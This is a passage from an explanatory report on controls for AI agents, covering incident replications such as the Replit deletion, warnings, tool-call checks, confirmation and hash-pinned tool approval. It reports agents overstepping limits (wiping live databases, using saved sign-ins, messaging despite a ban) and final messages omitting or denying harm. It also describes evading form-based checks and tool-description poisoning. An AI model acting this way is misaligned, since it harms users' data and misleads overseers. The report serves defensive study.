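All the wrappers together handled fewer timeouts than retrying alone. Some of the difference may be chance, because each fault had only ten scenarios. The same agent without wrappers handled eight server errors in the main comparison but five in this test. Still, a developer who adds a wrapper should test the whole combination again.

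### Model, harness or tool contract

Researchers disagree about where to focus. Some favor improving the model, because only the model or a person can judge whether a permitted action serves the user's purpose. A rule about charges, for example, can't determine which of two similar firms the manager meant. A better model also helps without changes to the tools. But a company can't inspect a trained tendency as it can a rule, it must retest each new model, and its scripts and CI bots don't benefit.

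In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) put control in the harness, the program that hosts the agent. The harness treats the model's output as a proposal and decides what to execute. They consider prompting and model training insufficient on their own, because somebody has to be able to establish afterwards who authorized an action and what limits applied. They offer no formal guarantee of safety, and their argument is mainly about design.

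Others want better tool contracts. The retry experiments support this view, because when a write took effect late, the number of duplicates depended far more on the tool's contract than on the model. However, contracts improve slowly because every service has to change. The company with the release job can add a rule to its own harness this week, but it can only ask the payment provider for a better contract.

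Until recently, there was little research on the tool side to inform this choice. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on AI agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with attacks through what the agent reads, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with failures in what it does, such as tool misuse. Most experiments on control layers described here date from 2026, and few have been independently replicated.

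## Prevention: testing whether a control would have stopped the harm

A control prevents a harm if the harm would have happened without the control and doesn't happen with it. Many controls are useful in other ways. Suppose the release job correctly charges 1,200 euros to C-1047, and then a bug makes it repeat the charge every minute.

| Control | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The provider refuses a second charge for the same invoice | The customer pays once | Prevention |
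| The control layer allows 5,000 euros per customer per day | The customer pays four times, 3,600 euros too much | Limited damage |
| The finance team gets an alert about repeated charges | The charges continue until somebody stops the job | Detection |
| The company refunds the extra charges | The customer gets the money back some days later | Recovery |

One incident can involve several of these. Nothing prevented the deletion of Lemkin's database at Replit, but a rollback restored the data, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. Responding to one incident can also help prevent the next. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, an agent in a simulated household wrote blocking rules after incidents. On a sample of 100 tasks, incidents fell from 67 in the first round, which had no rules, to 5 in the second and 2 in the third.

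*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts controls mainly by when they act. Preventive controls check a call before it runs, detective controls monitor it while it runs or afterwards, and corrective controls, such as a rollback, respond after someone notices a problem. Structural controls, such as sandboxes, apply whatever the model does. These labels describe a control's purpose, so a "preventive" control may still fail to prevent a particular accident.

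The number of calls a control has blocked also doesn't show whether it prevented harm. Kang and colleagues counted 1,745 blocked calls in their tests of POLAR, but they had no labels for which were harmful. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) was meant to compare coding agents with and without a gate that blocked forbidden requests, but the script ran them only with the gate. The results show how often an agent tried to cross a boundary, but not how often it would have succeeded without the gate.

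### What an incident report leaves open

An incident report can make it plausible that Lemkin would have kept his data with separate databases, but it describes only the run that took place. Testing the claim requires comparing runs with and without the shared database.

The report may also give the wrong cause. In October 2026, the finished season of a Swedish television show disappeared from a production server weeks before it was due to air. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor". The show's program director blamed a failed backup system, which explains why the editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage but not why the season disappeared. Restricting the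 agent's access would have prevented the loss if the newspaper sources are right, but perhaps not if TV4 is right.

The cause of the Kiro outage at AWS is also disputed. Ng and colleagues note that press reports described engineers letting the agent delete and recreate an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

Even when the cause has been identified correctly, an agent may not repeat its mistake in the next run. Khurdi (2026, *No Task Fails Every Time*) ran nine models repeatedly on business tasks and found no combination of model and task that caused damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6 made an irreversible change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs of one task. A single test run would miss this 84% of the time, and three runs would miss it about 60% of the time, since (27/32)³ ≈ 0.60. If somebody adds a control, repeats the task once and sees no damage,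 that run might have caused no damage without the control either.

Hindsight makes prevention look easier than it is. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, gave models the complete record of a failed run in a simulated online shop and asked them to replace one action. Software restored the shop to the moment before that action, and the original agent continued from there five times. The score was

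success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The second term subtracts successes the agent would have had anyway on another try. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. In a second test, a supervising model saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one, without being told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best at repairing failures afterwards, scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs when it had to act live. Part of the gap may come from the live test's rules, which allowed changes only immediately before irreversible actions.

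Many judgments about prevention come from reading incident reports. Ng and colleagues matched each of 52 incidents to the control that could have prevented or reduced the harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026) covers about 1,400 incidents and records what stopped each system or could have stopped it. These studies can show which kinds of control were missing, but they don't test whether adding one would have worked.

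Incident reports also omit facts needed to judge whether a control would have stopped the harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents and found that in nine, the reports didn't show whether the agent could have finished its task by permitted means. They also didn't give the number of attempts a control had blocked before one succeeded. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) grades the evidence for the mechanism behind 30 public incidents with coding agents. The grades range from a user's account alone to a reproduction or a confirmation, either in the code or by the maintainer. A reproduction is stronger evidence than an account, but it still takes a comparison to show which part of the setup mattered.

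### An incident with and without its cause

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds a reported incident twice on an isolated computer. One version contains the hazard blamed in the report, and the other, called the matched control, is identical except that it omits the hazard.

In the Replit rebuild, an agent has to fix a broken search for executives in a demo application during a code freeze. The agent can check its repair by running the application's tests, which recreate the table of executives each time. In the incident version, the tests do this in the live site's database, which wipes 1,206 records. In the matched control, they use a temporary database. Both versions have the same code freeze, broken search and reason to run the tests.

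For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is

τ = Pr[harm | do(*H*)] − Pr[harm | do(¬*H*)],

where *H* is the hazard and ¬*H* its absence. The notation "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out, instead of observing where it happens to occur. The two probabilities are estimated from the share of sessions that end in harm. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, so the effect across the models is about 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

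That figure is an average over different models. GPT-5.6-luna didn't wipe the records in any of 60 repeated incident sessions or 30 control sessions, so its estimated effect is zero. Its true harm rate could still be as high as about 6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

The Replit control gives the tests their own database, as a developer would to separate the environments, so it also tests a specific means of prevention. It worked in this rebuild even though the agent could still run the tests.

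The comparison is valid only if the hazard can cause the harm and is the only difference between the incident version and the control version. Before the main runs, a scripted agent that acts recklessly must cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control version, and a careful one must cause it in neither. Software compares the files, tools and prompts of the two versions. A model from a different company than the builder's then checks that an ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard. The builders must not add any rule, prohibition, pressure or hint that is not in the original report.

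AI agents find the reports and build the replications, but ordinary code determines whether harm occurred. It checks the final state of the files, databases and accounts instead of relying on what an agent says. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions, the final message omitted or denied the harm.

Wang and colleagues also had a different model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were almost the same, at 11 of 30 sessions in one set and 11 of 33 in the other. But for only 6 of the 11 incidents did both versions give the same result on whether the incident recurred, so the result for a single incident can depend on how someone rebuilds it.

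### Most real harm had no attacker

ROGUE-AI's agents collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked them against more detailed sources. They corrected 76 records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources, including the one for the Swedish television case. After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained in which an agent's chosen action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

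Only 72 of these caused harm in real use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on a product, and the rest came from developers' own evaluations and reports on attack campaigns. Of the 89 demonstrations, 76 used prompt injection, compared with 2 of the 72 incidents with real harm. There was no attacker in 62 of the 72. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* also separates real harm from demonstrations.

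The most common cause of real harm was a wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or amount (23 incidents). The second was unchecked authority (21 incidents), where an agent did roughly what the user wanted but took a drastic step that would normally need a confirmation or a limit. Ten agents went beyond the scope of their task, and seven broke an explicit instruction. The most common result was data loss (32 incidents).

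Models chose these labels, and the labels for cause are less certain than those for whether there was an attacker. When another model labeled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, its labels matched on the presence or absence of an attacker for 66 incidents, but on the cause for only 55. Like the registry, the catalog contains only incidents that became public.

### How often the models repeated the mistakes

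Wang and colleagues made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. None of the five was its developer's newest model at the time.

| Model | Incident sessions with harm | Control sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

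The hazards blamed for the incidents account for nearly all the harm. In a reconstruction of an incident at Australian government health portals, for example, agents used a browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

The choice of model mattered little. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. This favors controls on the environment and tools, though the five models don't cover the full range of ability. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models on the same set.

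The study's headline figure is an 89% reproduction rate, where a replication counts as reproduced if even one incident session ends in harm. In the main runs, the five models met this standard in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. For 32 of those 57, the difference from the control was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

In 23 of the 39 later reproductions, older or weaker models repeated the mistake in the unchanged rebuild. The other 16 mistakes recurred after Wang and colleagues gave agents more turns, restored details of the product or removed elements that weren't in the original reports. The 23 cases with older or weaker models show that a reported failure could happen, but also that a control built for it today might prevent nothing with a current model.

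### Warnings and rules

To learn why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed one element of the incident at a time. For each model, they used 7 to 11 replications in which that model had caused harm in at least two of its three sessions, so the rates below are much higher than those for the whole set.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
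| Irrelevant note after each tool reply | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| User repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task exists | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the full warning that running the tests will drop the production database worked better than a repeated rule such as "make no changes during the code freeze". This is presumably because an agent that treats the tests as a harmless check doesn't apply the rule to them.

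A separate test rewound 208 harmful sessions to the harmful step and let the same model choose again. In 118 of them, at least one change to the text reduced the rate of harm by half or more. In most of the 118, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. But in 42 of the 208 sessions, the agent took the step in at least four of five repeats and no change made enough difference, not even a warning immediately before the step. Most of these 42 sessions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

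A control layer needs information about a hazard to warn of it. If that information shows that the tests will drop the live database, the layer can also refuse to run them. Refusal works for scripts and for models that ignore warnings. A warning is more useful when refusal would block too much legitimate work, or when the evidence suggests danger but doesn't establish it.

In a rebuild of the attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, changing what agents could access was also more effective than giving them a rule. According to METR, some of the OpenAI agents had impossible tasks and used an unplanned message board to look for help. Wang and colleagues ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When the configuration listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without the key posted a request. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of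 the 70 agents posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though their prompt forbade messaging other workers. That run isn't directly comparable, because its prompt also contained a sentence about scoring. The rebuild also covers only the start of the incident, since no agent shared a key or tried to break out.

### Four kinds of defense

About half of the replications included a defense taken from the incident's report or the vendor's later fix. The counts below combine the results for all five models. In the last column, the researchers adapted the action to get around the defense.

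| Defense | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as permission lists and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

How well instructions prevented harm depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions under this defense, although they ran only 78 of the 198 sessions.

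Checks on tool calls prevented most of the harm until the researchers adapted the action to get around them. Some checks matched the form of an action, such as its wording or the path it used. Several forms can often have the same effect, and a list of forms to block made after one incident may not include the others. Data-flow tracking follows the data itself, so changing the form of the call makes less difference.

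The table's four rows cover different replications, so they don't give a precise estimate of how much harm each defense prevented. If a replication causes no harm without a defense, every defense will get a perfect result on it. A fair ranking would require running all four defenses on the same incidents and subtracting each one's harm rate from the rate with no defense.

GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without a defense (40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that it waited at the confirmation step, or that the user rejected steps the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation (63% to 81%) than without it (51% to 66%). These figures also come from different sets of replications, so the increase may not be due to confirmation.

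The simulated user approved only actions that the task called for and never got tired. A real person would probably approve a request to run the tests, since the request doesn't mention the live database. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a finding that users approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may deserve approval, but the figure suggests that people rarely interrupt an agent.

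### Approval tied to a tool's description

Whether tool approval prevents harm depends on what the approval covers. Suppose the company approves a tool called `post_announcement` after reading its description, and the tool's supplier later changes the description to include harmful instructions for the agent. If the control layer has stored only the approved name, it accepts the new version.

A hash prevents this substitution. It is a short string that software calculates from a text, and in practice even a small edit to the text produces a different hash. The control layer works as follows:

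1. When a person approves the tool, the layer saves the hash of its description.
2. Before each call, it calculates the hash of the current description.
3. If the two hashes match, the call can go ahead.
4. If they differ, the layer holds the call until someone approves the new description.

In a rebuild of such an incident, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name and in none of 16 when it depended on the hash. The hash rule doesn't require the model to detect the change, and it would work the same way for a script or a CI bot.

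The hash only shows that the description hasn't changed. A tool that was malicious from the start keeps its approval, and so does a remote tool whose code changes while its description stays the same. Harmless corrections to a description also change the hash, so users have to approve them.

### Limits of the replications

All the replications are simulations with invented data, and most ran in a single, simple agent program. Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the replications in two released products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, without approval prompts. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions.

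All six harmful sessions came from the same incident, in which an agent copies files whose contents are stored in Apple's iCloud, gets only empty placeholders and then deletes the originals. The other nine incidents caused no harm in either product. The rates for all 108 replications therefore can't serve as estimates of how often a product will fail. The results also don't show that the products were safer than the simulation, because the same two models caused harm in only 3 and 4 of 30 sessions in the researchers' own program.

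Some controls also differed from the incident in ways other than the hazard. In seven reproduced replications, no control passed the comparison of the two versions, so something other than the hazard may have caused part of the measured effect. In two others, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email counted as harm, regardless of what the model had decided.

Twelve replications never reproduced the harm, even with older models and further changes. Seven involved deletions or other destructive actions, including versions of the Kiro outage. Their reports described the harmful command but little of the session before it, so the builders had to guess what had led the agent to run it. In the other five, no model took the reported step. These results leave the cause blamed for each incident, and any control based on it, untested, but they don't show that the reports are false.

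Better records would make these tests easier, because incident reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool reply that came just before the harm. A company that records these details can test a control against its own incident without reconstructing it from a news story. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes scoring whether the surviving evidence is good enough for a replay before anyone attempts one.

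The designers of these defenses worked from the reports, so they already knew what had gone wrong. A rule that blocks the deletion of one particular database will look excellent when tested on a reconstruction of that deletion. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. It bases its rules on recorded failures of coding agents in 282 tasks and sets aside another 100 tasks for testing, so the rules have to work on failures that their designers didn't use.

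### Replaying old calls against new rules

A simpler test is to check whether a new rule would refuse the calls recorded in an incident. Squidbrake does this with the commands from 12 real incidents, according to Wang and colleagues. The test doesn't rerun a model, so it needs little compute and gives the same result every time. It can show that a rule would have refused the recorded command, but not what the agent would have done next. An agent that can't delete a database one way may stop, ask the user or try another way.

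Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, turn such a replay into a regression test, which software teams run after every change to make sure that an old fault hasn't returned. In one of their six cases, a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares led to an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test works as follows:

1. It takes the model's recorded output, including the faulty order, from the log.
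2. It sends this order to the current version of the trading tool.
3. It checks whether the tool blocks the order.

The tests failed with the old, unguarded tools and passed with the guarded ones in all six cases. A comparison test that also took the tool's reply from the log had the same result with and without the guard, because the guard never ran.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the guarded tools. Their tests detected every change that let the recorded harmful action through. But the tests could not detect 110 of the changes with these recordings, for example because the changes affected only orders of a different size. A guard can therefore pass the replay and still fail on a slightly different call, which fits the weakness ROGUE-AI found in checks on form. Chawla and Koul wrote the cases, guards and tests themselves and used simulated model outputs, so their results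 show that the method works but don't measure how many real accidents it would prevent.

A replay should also include legitimate calls, to reveal rules that block too much. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) replayed legitimate and attacker-requested calls from AgentDojo through a gateway. The gateway allowed every necessary call in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks and blocked 523 of 588 attacker goals. It blocked 99% of the goals in the banking tasks but only 66% in the travel tasks, where some attackers asked for a calendar event or a hotel review. These actions send nothing to an unfamiliar destination, so the gateway's rules had little to check.

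On a separate set of requests, the gateway at its chosen setting refused 75% of the adversarial requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. At a much stricter setting, it refused 98% of the adversarial requests but also 62% of the legitimate ones. These figures hold only if every harmful call reaches the gateway, which is one of the assumptions any control layer relies on.

Replays can also reveal controls that no longer prevent anything. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi collected 118 failures in a personal system that three AI agents edited daily, and replayed five of them with and without their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks. In three, the failure didn't occur in either condition, so the fix made no difference. In the fourth, the agent forgot to update a count in the documentation. This mistake recurred without the automatic check, and the check caught it every time.

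There were only three runs per condition, which is too few to rule out an occasional failure, as Khurdi's results show. Three clean runs are therefore a poor reason to remove a fix that protects against a serious mistake. There is also usually less reason to remove an unnecessary check that takes a few milliseconds than an unnecessary written rule that lengthens every prompt.
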